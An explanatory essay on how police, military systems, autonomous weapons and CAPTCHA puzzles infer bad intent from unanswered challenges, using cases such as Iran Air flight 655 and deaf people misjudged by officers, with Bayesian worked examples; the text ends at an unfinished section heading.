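# When AI Infers Intent from How People Respond to Its Signals

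## Why silence after a signal is weak evidence of intent

Websites, benefit offices, exam software and security cameras often decide whether to trust a person based on how that person responds to a challenge, meaning a prompt, question, warning or test to which the system expects a response. A website shows a puzzle, an agency posts a questionnaire, or a camera with a loudspeaker plays a warning to leave a car park. Noncompliance means no response, a late response or an unexpected one, whatever the cause. Many systems treat it as a sign of fraud, cheating, automation or hostility. This inference about intent goes wrong when people did not receive the challenge, did not understand it or could not do what it required. Deaf, blind and cognitively impaired people are more likely than most to be misjudged this way, as are people who do not speak the language of the challenge.

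People make the same inference without machines, and some of the clearest cases come from policing. In September 2017, Oklahoma City police officers investigating a hit-and-run went to a house and found Magdiel Sanchez, a deaf 35-year-old, on the porch with a metal pipe about two feet long. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that Sanchez left the porch and walked towards the two officers, and did not obey the commands they shouted. Witnesses were yelling "he can't hear you". When he was about 15 feet away, one officer fired a Taser and the other a gun, and Sanchez died at the scene. His father had driven the car in the hit-and-run, and Sanchez had not been in it. A neighbour said Sanchez always carried a stick because of stray dogs and wrote notes when he stopped to visit.

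The officers had more to go on than silence, since a man approaching with a metal pipe is alarming even if no one has spoken to him. But the unanswered commands changed what his approach seemed to mean. Continuing to walk after an order is a choice to disobey only if the person heard the order. The National Association of the Deaf condemned the shooting and argued that failed communication between police and deaf people often leads to needless injury or death. In a lawsuit over a more recent shooting, the family of Charles Back, a 69-year-old veteran whom police killed in Apache Junction, Arizona, similarly says that he was deaf and could not hear an order to drop a BB gun (Sosin, 2026, *Lawsuit*).

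### Four conditions of compliance

A person complies with a challenge only if they received it, understood it, were able to do what it required, and were willing to. Whichever of these conditions is missing, an observer sees only that the expected response did not come. Only willingness has anything to do with intent. Noncompliance is refusal if the person received and understood the challenge and could have complied; otherwise it is inability.

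A person must meet every condition to comply, so small failures add up. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone in a crowd is willing to comply, 95% receive the challenge, 95% of those understand it, and 95% of those can act on it. About 86% will comply (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), and the other 14% will look uncooperative even though they are willing.

People often miss signals, even when they can see and hear perfectly well. The Oklahoma City officers themselves missed the neighbours' shouted warning. Their captain attributed this to the "tunnel vision" that sets in when someone has a weapon out, not to a decision to ignore the warning. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, the computer security researcher Cranor cites an eye-tracking study which found that most people visiting encrypted websites do not even try to look for the browser's lock icon. She adds that designers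 easily overlook this kind of failure, in which the software displays the message properly but the user does not notice it.

Deafness is also invisible. In August 2024, a Phoenix police officer called out to Tyron McAlpin, a deaf man with cerebral palsy, to stop as he walked through a parking lot. Arizona Public Radio (2024) reported that the officer then got out and told him to take a seat, and that a struggle began at once, in which the officer says McAlpin swung at him. Two officers punched McAlpin, and one of them shocked him with a Taser at least four times. He spent 24 days in jail on felony charges, which the county attorney later dismissed, according to Michigan Public's *Phoenix police allegedly beat, repeatedly tased deaf Black man* (2024). Another man had falsely accused him of assault and theft, so the officers suspected him before he failed to answer. The department said in its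 defence that nothing the officers heard or saw indicated that McAlpin was hearing impaired. Even if that is accurate, it is a poor reason to rule out deafness, because an observer who considers inability only after seeing evidence of it will treat most deaf strangers as hearing people who are refusing to cooperate.

The city's police chief and an appeals board disagreed about whether the officers had behaved acceptably. The chief suspended three of them for 24 hours each (KJZZ, 2025). The board then rescinded one suspension and reduced another to a written reprimand, according to ABC15's *Suspensions canceled for Phoenix cops who punched, tased deaf man*.

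A person can fail to understand a message even when both sides know it is being sent. Tom Garro, a deaf 79-year-old Lyft driver, knew that the sheriff's deputy who pulled him over in Pinal County, Arizona, in January 2026 was talking to him. Garro said in Phoenix New Times' *Pinal County deputies roughed up a deaf, 79-year-old Lyft driver* that he gestured that he could not hear, but the deputy kept talking. His passenger said that the deputy insisted Garro could understand him, even when she tried to explain. After a long wait, Garro got out to open her door, and the deputy took him to the ground. The county attorney has since charged Garro with passive resisting arrest and failure to comply with a police officer. In Phoenix New Times' *Elderly deaf man tackled by sheriff's deputy charged with resisting arrest*, a defence lawyer not involved in the case pointed out that a person must be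 able to understand a command to obey it.

The same stop shows that a person can be silent solely because he is unable to reply. Medics used a phone to ask Garro whether he was hurt, but he could not answer because he speaks with his hands and the deputies had cuffed them behind his back.

Switching to another medium helps, but less reliably than hearing people tend to assume. In *Communicating with People Who Are Deaf or Hard of Hearing*, the US Department of Justice warns officers that lip-readers can make out only about a third of spoken words on average, that a person wearing a hearing aid may still not hear them, and that some people who sign read and write English poorly. A written note therefore helps only some deaf people.

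Even when someone could have responded to a signal and chose not to, that is weak evidence that they mean harm. Cranor distinguishes malicious attackers from people who do not understand a security task, are not capable of it, or are not motivated to do it. Unmotivated people are unwilling in a sense, but they are not attacking anything.

Courts have faced a version of this problem for well over a century, because lawyers often argue that a defendant who heard an accusation and did not deny it has admitted it. *Wilson v. City of Pine Bluff* (Arkansas Court of Appeals, 1982) lists what to consider before drawing that conclusion. The person must have heard the statement, understood it, known about its subject and been "physically and psychologically able to speak", and both the statement and the speaker must have been such that an innocent person would have denied it. These factors closely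 match the four conditions. *8.05 Admission by Adopted Statement*, from the guide to evidence in New York State courts, sets similar requirements and bars lawyers from treating a failure to answer a written statement as agreement with it. It also quotes the state's highest court calling such silence "most dangerous evidence".

In the federal appeal *United States v. Flecha* (1976), Circuit Judge Friendly found that a trial judge had erred by letting a jury treat a defendant's silence as agreement. Customs agents had lined up several men arrested over a shipment of marijuana, and one of them remarked, apparently to Flecha, that if they were caught, they were caught. Flecha was silent. The trial judge checked only whether Flecha could have heard the remark, and let the jury hear it after learning that he had been standing six to twelve inches away. Friendly reasoned that a person must hear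 a statement before silence can count as agreement, but that hearing it is not enough, and that a man under arrest has obvious reasons to keep quiet. He quoted the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, for whom the inference is safe "only when no other explanation is equally consistent with silence".

These rules apply to trials and do not bind a guard at a gate or a piece of software, either of which may have only seconds to act. The same logic still applies, and it can be expressed in numbers.

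### Bayes' rule and the unanswered warning

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

odds of bad intent after the silence = odds before the silence × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The odds before the silence come from the base rate, the share of people with bad intent among everyone challenged. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely someone with bad intent is to stay silent than someone without it. If both kinds of people stay silent equally often, the ratio is 1 and the silence carries no information about intent.

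The numbers in this example are invented. A loudspeaker warns people to move away from a building, and one in a hundred of them means harm. Among those who can hear the warning, 80% of the people who mean harm ignore it, and so do 2% of the innocent, who may be distracted, stubborn or convinced that it is meant for someone else. The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 2, or 40. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 40 gives 40 to 99, so the probability that someone who can hear the warning but ignores it means harm is about 29%.

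Nearly everyone who cannot hear the warning stays put. Suppose 95% of the ill-intentioned and 90% of the innocent do, and the rest leave for their own reasons or because they saw others leave. The likelihood ratio is now 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06, so the probability of bad intent stays near 1%.

| | People who can hear | People who cannot hear |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of bad intent before the warning | 1% | 1% |
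| Ill-intentioned people who ignore it | 80% | 95% |
| Innocent people who ignore it | 2% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio | 40 | about 1.06 |
| Probability of bad intent after silence | about 29% | about 1.1% |

Even in the favourable column, where the ratio is 40, seven out of ten people who ignore the warning are innocent. At this base rate, innocent people outnumber the others by 99 to 1, so the small fraction of innocent people who ignore the warning is still larger than the number of others who do.

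Lord Justice Bowen, an English judge, used similar reasoning in 1891. Under his test, which Friendly quotes, silence is no evidence of an admission unless the circumstances make it more probable that a man would answer the charge than that he would not. Bowen's test compares how likely a person is to answer or stay silent, whereas a likelihood ratio compares how likely silence is from a guilty person and from an innocent one. But the two tests agree in this example, where an innocent hearing person responds to the loudspeaker 98% of the time and an innocent deaf person 10% of the time.

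Repeating the warning can make the error worse. If a designer treats each silence as fresh evidence and multiplies by 40 again, two silences give a ratio of 1,600 and a probability of bad intent of about 94%. This calculation is valid only if whatever caused the first silence has no bearing on the second. A passing distraction might roughly meet that condition, but deafness does not, because a person who could not hear the first warning cannot hear the second either. An observer then learns hardly more from ten warnings through the same loudspeaker than from one. Repetition adds much more when the warning is given through another sense, language or medium.

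### What an overall error rate conceals

A real loudspeaker addresses both people who can hear it and people who cannot. Suppose that 5% of innocent people cannot hear the warning. (The Department of Justice says up to nine percent of people have some degree of hearing loss, but many of them would hear a loudspeaker well enough.) If 90% of those who cannot hear it do not respond, that is 4.5% of all innocent people (0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045). If 2% of those who can hear it also do not respond, that adds another 1.9% (0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019), for a total of 6.4%. People who cannot hear the warning are therefore about 70% of the innocent people who do not respond (0.045 ÷ 0.064), although they are only 5% of all innocent people.

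Suppose the system accuses everyone who stays silent, and its operator checks how well it works. The false accusation rate, meaning the share of innocent people whom the system treats as ill-intentioned, is 6.4% overall. If 5% of the ill-intentioned cannot hear, the same share as among the innocent, the system classifies about 93% of all people correctly. The operator might well find those figures tolerable, but they don't show that the false accusation rate is 2% for people who can hear and 90% for people who cannot. Averaging also distorts the probability that a silent person means harm. That probability is about 11% over the whole population, which is far too low for people who can hear and about ten times too high for those who cannot.

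The smaller the group that cannot hear the warning, the less it raises the overall rate of false accusations. If only 0.5% of innocent people cannot hear it, the overall rate is 2.4%, compared with 2% if everyone could. A trial on a thousand innocent volunteers would include about five people who cannot hear the warning, and a busy engineer could easily dismiss their four or five false accusations as noise. The website inclusivedesign.ca makes this complaint about AI systems in general: disabled people are statistical minorities by definition, developers optimise for the typical user, and evaluators who rely on statistics dismiss the resulting harm as anecdotal or insignificant.

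The obvious remedy is to compute the false accusation rate separately for each group, but that requires knowing who belongs to which. Ridhi Shetty, a policy lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, explains in CSIS's *Disability Discrimination and Automated Surveillance Technologies* why such data are scarce. Some people conceal a disability because of stigma, others have no diagnosis or do not think of themselves as disabled, and the same disability can affect two people quite differently. Her colleague Lydia X. Z. Brown adds that many disabled people have good reason not to give developers their data. The research is patchy too. In *Toward a Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025) reviewed 76 papers and found 175 instances of harm, but they note that most earlier work had looked at one type of system or one disability community. Counting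 instances shows that harm occurs, but it does not give the false accusation rate for deaf people or any other group.

### The case for challenges

Challenges are still useful. Playing a recorded sentence is much cheaper than sending a guard, and most innocent people lose only a few seconds by complying. In the invented example, take 10,000 people who can hear, 100 of whom mean harm. After one warning, 278 have not responded, including 80 of the 100 who mean harm. A guard can speak to 278 people far more easily than to 10,000. Someone who moves away has about a 0.2% probability of meaning harm, down from 1% before the warning.

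Challenges may also deter. An intruder who hears a voice and leaves has done no damage, and nobody has had to accuse anyone. But the better a warning deters people with bad intent, the weaker silence becomes as evidence of that intent. Suppose the warning becomes so effective that only 20% of ill-intentioned people who can hear it ignore it, instead of 80%. The likelihood ratio then falls from 40 to 10, and the probability of bad intent after silence falls from 29% to about 9%.

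When someone could comply but refuses, the refusal is evidence of intent, and sometimes strong evidence. In the Arkansas case, a woman told police that she lived in the house and wanted Joe Wilson out. Wilson was within two feet of her and did not dispute it. The officers told him he would be arrested if he didn't leave and asked him several times to go, but he said he would not. There was no serious doubt that he had heard the officers, understood them and was able to leave, so his conduct was good evidence of what he wanted. The appeal judges upheld his conviction for trespass.

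A harder objection is that allowing for inability invites people to fake it. A burglar, for example, could pretend not to have heard. This is a serious reason not to excuse silence automatically, but it does not raise the likelihood ratio for people who really cannot hear. A system therefore needs evidence about which condition failed, and there are methods for estimating that. Evidence of intent can also come from elsewhere. In one of the Department of Justice's examples, officers arrive to find a bleeding victim, a deaf man holding a weapon, and eyewitnesses who saw him strike the victim. The officers may arrest him without waiting for an interpreter because their grounds do not depend on how he responds to them.

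How much certainty an operator needs depends on how they plan to respond. Acting on a silence does more good than harm, on average, when the probability of bad intent times the harm of missing it exceeds the probability of innocence times the harm of a wrong accusation. If the probability of bad intent is 29%, missing a real threat has to be about 2.5 times as harmful as accusing an innocent person. That condition is easy to meet if a guard only walks over to look, and much harder to meet if the response is force, arrest or the loss of someone's income. For people who cannot hear the warning, missing a real threat has to be about 94 times as harmful. A cautious response can be reasonable for both groups, but a harsh one needs much better evidence than silence.

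### What falls outside the subject

Many systems flag people without asking anything of them. The CSIS interview covers several used in schools, including microphones meant to detect aggression, which have flagged slamming locker doors and loud laughter, and software that uses attendance and grades to predict who will drop out. Disabled people may fare badly under these systems too, for the related reason that the software treats departures from a norm as suspicious. But these systems issue no challenge before the judgement, so there is no response to misread and the four conditions do not apply. Some cases fall only partly within the subject. In Tyron McAlpin's case, the relevant part is the officer's call to stop, which McAlpin could not hear, and not the stranger's false accusation that sent police after him.

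## Military challenges and the recognition of surrender, 1988 to 2026

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf after the airliner did not answer its radio calls. The plane was on a scheduled trip from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and all 290 people on board died. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which presents the findings of a military inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, gives the frequency and minute of each warning and the wording of most, so readers can consider whether the airliner's crew could have complied with each one.

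### The warnings to flight 655

American ships called on two frequencies, one for military aircraft in distress and one for civilian aircraft. The quoted words in the table show how each call addressed the plane.

| Minutes after take-off | Military frequency (243 MHz) | Civilian frequency (121.5 MHz) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | "Unidentified Iranian aircraft" | |
| 3 | | "Unknown aircraft" |
| 4 | "Iranian fighter" | "Unidentified aircraft" |
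| 5 | "Iran aircraft fighter", then "Iranian F-14" | "Unknown aircraft" |
| 6 | | The frigate USS Sides calls the aircraft by its transponder code, 6760 |
| 7 | A call giving course and speed | |

The crew could not have received any of the calls on the military frequency, 243 MHz. UPI (1988) reported that investigators from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, found that the airliner had no equipment for it. The investigators counted seven calls on that frequency and Fogarty counted five, but both counted four on the civilian frequency. An American notice to pilots the previous September had asked them to listen on either frequency, so it did not require airliners to carry a military radio.

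The civilian calls are harder to judge. The airline had told its crews to monitor 121.5 MHz at all times. Fogarty thought the pilot probably was not doing so, because he was busy climbing away from the airport and talking to two air traffic control centres. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the failure to monitor the frequency and respond "significantly negligent". Neither man had the plane's flight recorders. ICAO (1989) found that the crew were properly qualified and saw no indication that they were unfit to fly.

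A crew that was listening would still have had to work out that the calls were meant for them. The Vincennes gave a course and speed, and once a position, but Fogarty judged such warnings ambiguous because they did not make clear to pilots which aircraft the ship was addressing. The Sides made a clearer call that included the aircraft's transponder code, which a transponder sends in reply to radar signals. The control tower had told the pilot to set his to 6760, so he could have recognised the number. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Warning to Iran Jet Came Seconds Before Attack, Report Says*, the ICAO team found that this was the only warning specific to flight 655, and that it came about 40 seconds before the missiles hit. Fogarty recommended including the transponder code in future warnings. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, rejected his wording because he considered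 a revised warning already in use adequate.

The Vincennes also tried a nonverbal signal. When the aircraft was about 20 miles away, the captain, Will Rogers, had it illuminated with fire-control radar, the kind that guides missiles. Fighters normally carry equipment that detects this radar, but airliners do not, and the investigators noted that the Navy expected no reaction from airliners. The radar signal had the same defect as the military radio, since a second channel helps only if an innocent person can receive it.

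The pilot had working radio contact with air traffic control. He made a routine position report in the same minute that the missiles struck, so he was able and willing to talk. But American ships had few civilian-band radios, which made it hard for them to monitor the distress frequency and speak to controllers at the same time. The controllers either did not hear the warnings or did not pass them on.

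Complying with a challenge could also be dangerous. On 8 June a British Airways crew near Dubai had answered a challenge from another American warship, turned as directed, and immediately had a near miss with another civilian aircraft.

### How silence entered the decision

About three minutes after flight 655 took off, the officer coordinating air defence on the Vincennes told the task force commander that he had warned the aircraft and that it had ignored the challenge. By then the ship had made one call that the plane could not receive and at most one that it could. The word "ignored" assumes that the pilot heard. Fogarty wrote more carefully that it is "impossible to know whether a particular aircraft has heard a challenge" unless it replies or turns away.

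The aircraft's silence was one of more than a dozen reasons Rogers gave for firing. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, the aircraft was heading straight for his ship, and his crew were telling him that it was descending and speeding up. But silence also shaped the plan to fire. Rogers had asked for permission to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, and the commander agreed on condition that he warn it first. Rogers held fire when the aircraft passed 20 miles, partly because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it, and fired at about 10 miles.

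Under Bayes' rule, silence on 243 MHz could not raise the probability that the aircraft was an attacker rather than an airliner. An airliner with no receiver for that frequency is always silent, so the likelihood ratio of attacker to airliner was at most 1, however many calls the ship made. For the civilian frequency, the ratio depended on how often airline crews listened and recognised that a call was for them, and the Navy had almost no experience from which to estimate this. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges, of which two went to airliners and 125 to Iranian military aircraft.

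Those 125 challenges also provide some evidence about the base rate of attacks. The Iranian air force's last confirmed attack on a ship had been in February, so as far as the investigators knew, none of the military aircraft challenged that month had gone on to attack one. Even an F-14 that did not answer a challenge was much more likely to be on patrol than on an attack run, although a gunfight on the surface made an attack more plausible than usual.

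The case for firing rested on the danger of holding fire against a hostile aircraft. An aircraft had attacked the frigate USS Stark in 1987, and the Navy had since told commanders that they need not wait for someone to shoot at them. In April 1988, on a day of open combat, the USS Wainwright had fired on an Iranian warplane that kept approaching after repeated warnings. Inferring hostile intent from silence seems to have been sound in that case. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding. Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and recommended no disciplinary action against anyone.

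### What Aegis recorded and what the crew believed

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays their course, speed and altitude. Aegis recordings show that flight 655 climbed continuously until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, when it was flying at about 380 knots inside its assigned air corridor. The only transponder code Aegis recorded from the flight was 6760, in a mode that civilian aircraft use.

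The crew believed the airliner was a descending Iranian F-14. An operator using a separate device saw a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced it. He had left the device set to the area around Bandar Abbas as the airliner flew on, so the signal could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. In the last minute or so, another sailor repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending. The air-defence coordinator passed this on without looking at the readout in front of him, which would have shown it climbing. Several of the crew later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, but the airliner passed through that height only as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

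Some of these errors reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe at first described the plane as diving and outside its normal corridor, and that Fogarty's findings contradicted both claims.

Navy medical officers suggested that the sailor calling out the descent had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they already expect. In Crist's account, the sailor had no doubt that an F-14 was approaching and not acknowledging repeated warnings, and this may have made it easier to misread the numbers. If so, the silence counted twice toward the decision to fire, directly and through the false report of a descent.

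Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis. Crowe doubted that the mistaken identification mattered. Without it, he argued, the aircraft would have kept its first label, "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. An approaching aircraft with that label has to prove that it is harmless, and flight 655 could not do so without hearing the challenges. Its civilian transponder code was not proof either, because the Navy had seen Iranian military aircraft transmit civilian codes and follow civilian routes.

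The captain of the Sides, about 18 miles away, decided that the same silent aircraft was no threat. He considered its path relative to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar emissions and what had happened on earlier flights. Two of his crew remembered identifying it as a regular Iranian passenger flight. His position was easier, because the aircraft was not flying toward his ship and he was not in a gunfight. Still, none of the evidence he considered required an answer from the pilot.

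### Surrender to an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. By that definition, some have existed for decades, including the guns that many navies use to shoot down incoming missiles. If such a weapon attacks people, it has to recognise surrender, which the law obliges every attacker to respect. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks on anyone who is, or should be, recognised as *hors de combat* (out of the fight). This includes anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

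Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, argues that recognising surrender will be difficult for machines even if they can tell a soldier from a civilian. Sparrow's first reason is that spotting a person with a rifle requires finding an object, but recognising surrender requires identifying actions, such as dropping the rifle, leaving cover and raising hands. The machine may have to identify these actions through smoke, in poor light and while moving.

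His second reason is that surrender is hard to interpret. The actions that signal it differ between countries and kinds of unit, and the two sides may not share conventions. Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender fundamentally requires recognising intentions, and he identifies three. A soldier who surrenders intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control, intends the enemy to see this, and intends to make it so plain that missing it would be negligent. The machine must also allow for deceit, because soldiers sometimes pretend to surrender and then open fire, a war crime known as perfidy. A weapon that accepts every raised hand as surrender is easy to fool, but training it to discount the gesture will lead it to kill people who are surrendering sincerely.

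Sparrow considers three standards for how well a machine must recognize surrender: how well soldiers do now, how well they would do if they made every reasonable effort, and near perfection. Someone who cares only about reducing deaths should accept the first, but someone who thinks each surrendering person has a right not to be attacked will want at least the second, because sending a machine does not reduce what is owed to that person.

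Sparrow also considers ways around the problem. A weapon could ask a human for permission before every attack, but it would be useless where communications fail or events move too fast. It could attack only units that are firing, but enemies would soon learn to hold their fire when it was near. Soldiers could carry radio beacons that signal surrender. This might work for ships and armoured vehicles, but irregular fighters are unlikely to have beacons, and if a beacon became the only valid signal, anyone who had lost theirs could not surrender. Sparrow prefers to confine these weapons to settings where surrender is easy to recognise or rarely happens. Tank crews, for example, usually surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and climbing out.

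### Why the time to impact matters

Sparrow thinks a weapon's inability to recognise surrender matters much less when the weapon is on a "tight leash", meaning that little time passes between launch and impact and that a person has already observed the possible targets. In his example, the crew of an enemy ship surrender while a torpedo is already in the water. In his view, their deaths are a tragedy but not a crime as long as the ship was a legitimate target at launch, because the person who fired had the duty to look for signs of surrender and did so.

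On a "long leash", a weapon may wait or travel for a long time and choose targets that nobody had in mind when they launched it. An underwater drone, for example, might hunt all military ships across a wide area. More people will have had time to surrender, and nobody has checked whether any particular target has. One could argue that the launch is acceptable if the chance of hitting someone who has surrendered is low enough. Sparrow says he remains conflicted, but he raises two doubts about this argument. The duty to take precautions may be owed to each person in danger, in which case a low average risk does not satisfy it. Knowingly using a weapon that cannot recognise surrender may also come too close to ordering that there be no survivors, which the law forbids.

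Flight 655 shows that the tight leash offers limited protection. The Vincennes fired from about 10 miles, and its missiles struck within the same minute, but the people who fired had already misjudged the aircraft. A short flight time leaves that judgement to humans without making it more accurate.

### The case that machines can recognise surrender

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, the military ethicist Wood (2026) argues that a weapon does not have to read minds to follow the principle of distinction, which requires combatants to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones and attack only the lawful ones. Wood points out that Protocol I protects someone who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, which places the burden on the person surrendering. People usually surrender by laying down their weapons and raising their hands, showing a white flag, or saying so, and these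 acts also tend to leave them less able to fight. Wood argues that machines can reliably recognise such patterns, and cites claims that some South Korean sentry weapons can already demand surrender aloud and recognise several signs of it.

Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, likewise hold that recognising surrender requires only knowing which actions count as surrender, not sensitivity to context. They criticise a 2021 article by Steven Umbrello and Wood for claiming the opposite, so Wood has apparently moved towards their view since then. They also argue that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier. In Afghanistan, American soldiers saw women cutting grass and mistook their sickles for guns. The soldiers inferred hostile intent from earlier attacks in the area and shot at the women, killing one and injuring four. Exhaustion, fear and expectation, which machines do not have,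 produce errors like this.

The Vincennes case gives this argument some support, because Aegis showed the correct altitude when the sailors had it wrong. But Aegis could not determine why the pilot was silent. Even without human stress, a machine that follows the rule "assume hostile until answered" would make the same mistake every time a harmless aircraft did not answer.

Wood has the stronger argument about plain gestures. Sparrow was writing in 2015, when moving machines could not yet recognise objects reliably, and even then he accepted that a robot might recognise a surrendering tank crew. His point about deceit is harder to answer. Wood notes that a person who keeps fighting while waving a white flag does not become immune from attack. This covers deceit that is visible at the time, but not how a machine should respond when soldiers who faked a surrender an hour ago raise their hands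 again.

### People who cannot signal

Wood's reading of the law does not cover people who cannot make the gesture, so other rules have to protect them. Protocol I protects combatants who are unconscious, or so incapacitated by wounds or sickness that they cannot defend themselves, without requiring any signal from them. Civilians do not have to signal either. They keep their protection unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and the law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. A deaf villager who does not answer a sentry weapon's shouted demand therefore loses no legal protection by staying silent. The danger is that the weapon's designers will treat the missing gesture as if it removed that protection.

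How much an attacker must notice depends on the circumstances. The legal test is whether someone "should be recognized" as out of the fight, and Wood explains that courts judge this by the information reasonably available at the time. A soldier clearing a trench can see and hear wounded people whom a pilot overhead cannot, so the soldier must notice more. Wood applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons, so what they can reasonably be expected to detect depends on their sensors and distance. This could reward a military for buying weapons that detect little, but Wood holds that attackers must at least be able to recognise incapacitated people or else use weapons that cannot attack unless an enemy is clearly not incapacitated. A weapon that guaranteed the death of every enemy combatant would be unlawful.

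The second option is more useful for people who cannot respond, because it requires positive evidence of a threat. Wood similarly recommends holding fire until a person does something violent when fighters wear no uniforms. Trabucco and Heller endorse limiting weapons to unquestionably lawful categories of target, and admit that this makes the weapons less effective. Such limits also depend on the machine identifying objects correctly. Wood imagines a drone that mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols, and a crutch or a white cane could presumably cause the same error.

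Less lethal weapons do not remove the problem. Some use microwaves to drive people out of an area, and Sparrow warns that they may burn people who cannot leave. The pain works as a challenge, and the only accepted response is to move, so it continues for anyone who cannot move away because they are trapped or use a wheelchair.

Governments disagree about whether better recognition would be enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to rule out using autonomous weapons against people, partly because deciding who is out of the fight requires people to make difficult judgements about conduct and intent in context. In 2021 Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand told the UN expert group on these weapons that machines cannot replace human judgement in applying the law. By late that year, nearly seventy states had indicated support for a treaty banning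 some or all such weapons, but the states most active in developing them had not. In 2025 the expert group was still debating how to define them.

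## CAPTCHA puzzles and the people who cannot solve them, 2000 to 2017

Most web users have had to prove that they are human. For years they usually did so by solving a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for automated programs. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the early versions and coined the name, which stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart".

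In the classic CAPTCHA, someone filling in a form, for instance to open an email account, sees a picture of a few letters and digits next to an empty box. The site tilts the characters, squeezes them together or draws lines across them, because programs can easily read clean text. The visitor types the characters into the box, and the form goes through if they match the answer the site has stored. Otherwise, the site rejects the form and usually offers a new picture.

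### What a wrong answer shows

A CAPTCHA puzzle tests whether a visitor can read distorted characters and type them. When a visitor fails, the site owner concludes that the visitor is a program whose operator means to abuse the site. But the puzzle does not measure intent, and people who mean harm can pass it. May (2003), in *Inaccessibility of Visually-Oriented Anti-Robot Tests*, pointed out that spammers could pay someone to solve hundreds of puzzles an hour. Bursztein, Bethard and colleagues (2010), in *How Good are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?*, tried an underground service that sold answers for half a cent each.

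A failure is also much weaker evidence than a pass. *User Perception of CAPTCHAs* (Reddy and Cheng, 2024) cites a design target under which people succeed at least 90% of the time and programs less than 0.01% of the time. If a puzzle just meets that target, a person is 9,000 times as likely as a program to pass, but a program is only about ten times as likely as a person to fail. If, hypothetically, one visitor in ten is a program, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 53% that a visitor who fails is a program, so almost half of those who fail are human. A blind visitor faced with a picture is about as likely to fail as a program, so failure does almost nothing to distinguish the two.

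Most sites let people try again, which helps the typical visitor a great deal, because someone who fails one puzzle in ten at random will fail three in a row only once in a thousand times. But a blind visitor can't see the new pictures either, so trying again doesn't help, just as repeating a spoken warning doesn't help a deaf person.

Google's widely used reCAPTCHA service sometimes withholds the audio version that blind people rely on, according to *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (Sajka, White and Cooper, 2021). Visitors instead see a notice that their computer or network "may be sending automated queries" and that, "to protect our users", Google cannot process the request.

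### Distorted text

Blind people generally use the web through a screen reader, a program that turns the text on a page into speech or braille. Screen readers cannot read pictures, so web designers normally attach a written description. Describing a CAPTCHA image would also give the answer to automated programs, so blind visitors get no usable version of the puzzle.

People with low vision may see the picture but be unable to separate characters that the site has deliberately crowded together. Dyslexia and other learning disabilities also make distorted characters hard to identify, even with good eyesight. Many sighted people without disabilities struggle too. Only 28% of the people Reddy and Cheng surveyed said they could always solve a CAPTCHA at the first attempt, and some complained that they could not tell a 9 from a g, or two v's from a w.

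Even when the characters do not spell a word, someone who reads Arabic or Thai may not know the Latin alphabet well enough to recognise a bent or broken letter, and their keyboard may lack the keys to type it. Puzzles built from English words also give fluent English readers an advantage, because they can guess an obscured letter from the rest of the word.

### Audio

In Internet News' *Is Google Shutting Out The Blind?*, the web usability expert Jakob Nielsen recommended the obvious remedy, which was to offer a sound clip as well as a picture. In an audio puzzle, a recorded voice reads out digits, letters or words for the visitor to type. Programs can transcribe clear speech, so sites distort the voice or play other voices behind it. Four people with good hearing tested an early version at Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, for a news report, and none of them could understand it.

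Deaf people cannot use audio puzzles, and people with partial hearing loss or an auditory processing disorder may not be able to pick the voice out of the noise. Blind people who hear well still have difficulty because a sound is gone once it has played, while a picture stays on the screen as long as needed. Sajka and colleagues note that few audio puzzles have a reliable replay button, so a listener who misses one digit often has to start again with a new puzzle. The screen reader may also talk over the clip as the listener moves from the play button to the answer box. In 2009, Bigham and Cavender designed controls that work from inside the answer box, which made screen-reader users more accurate.

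Audio puzzles can be harder than picture puzzles for people with cognitive disabilities. A list of their difficulties, which Sajka quoted in an email to a web standards mailing list, includes understanding a distorted computer voice, completing several steps before time runs out and working out what the buttons do. Non-English audio puzzles were very rare. In 2021 Sajka and colleagues knew of only one independent provider that supported a significant number of the world's languages.

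### Image grids

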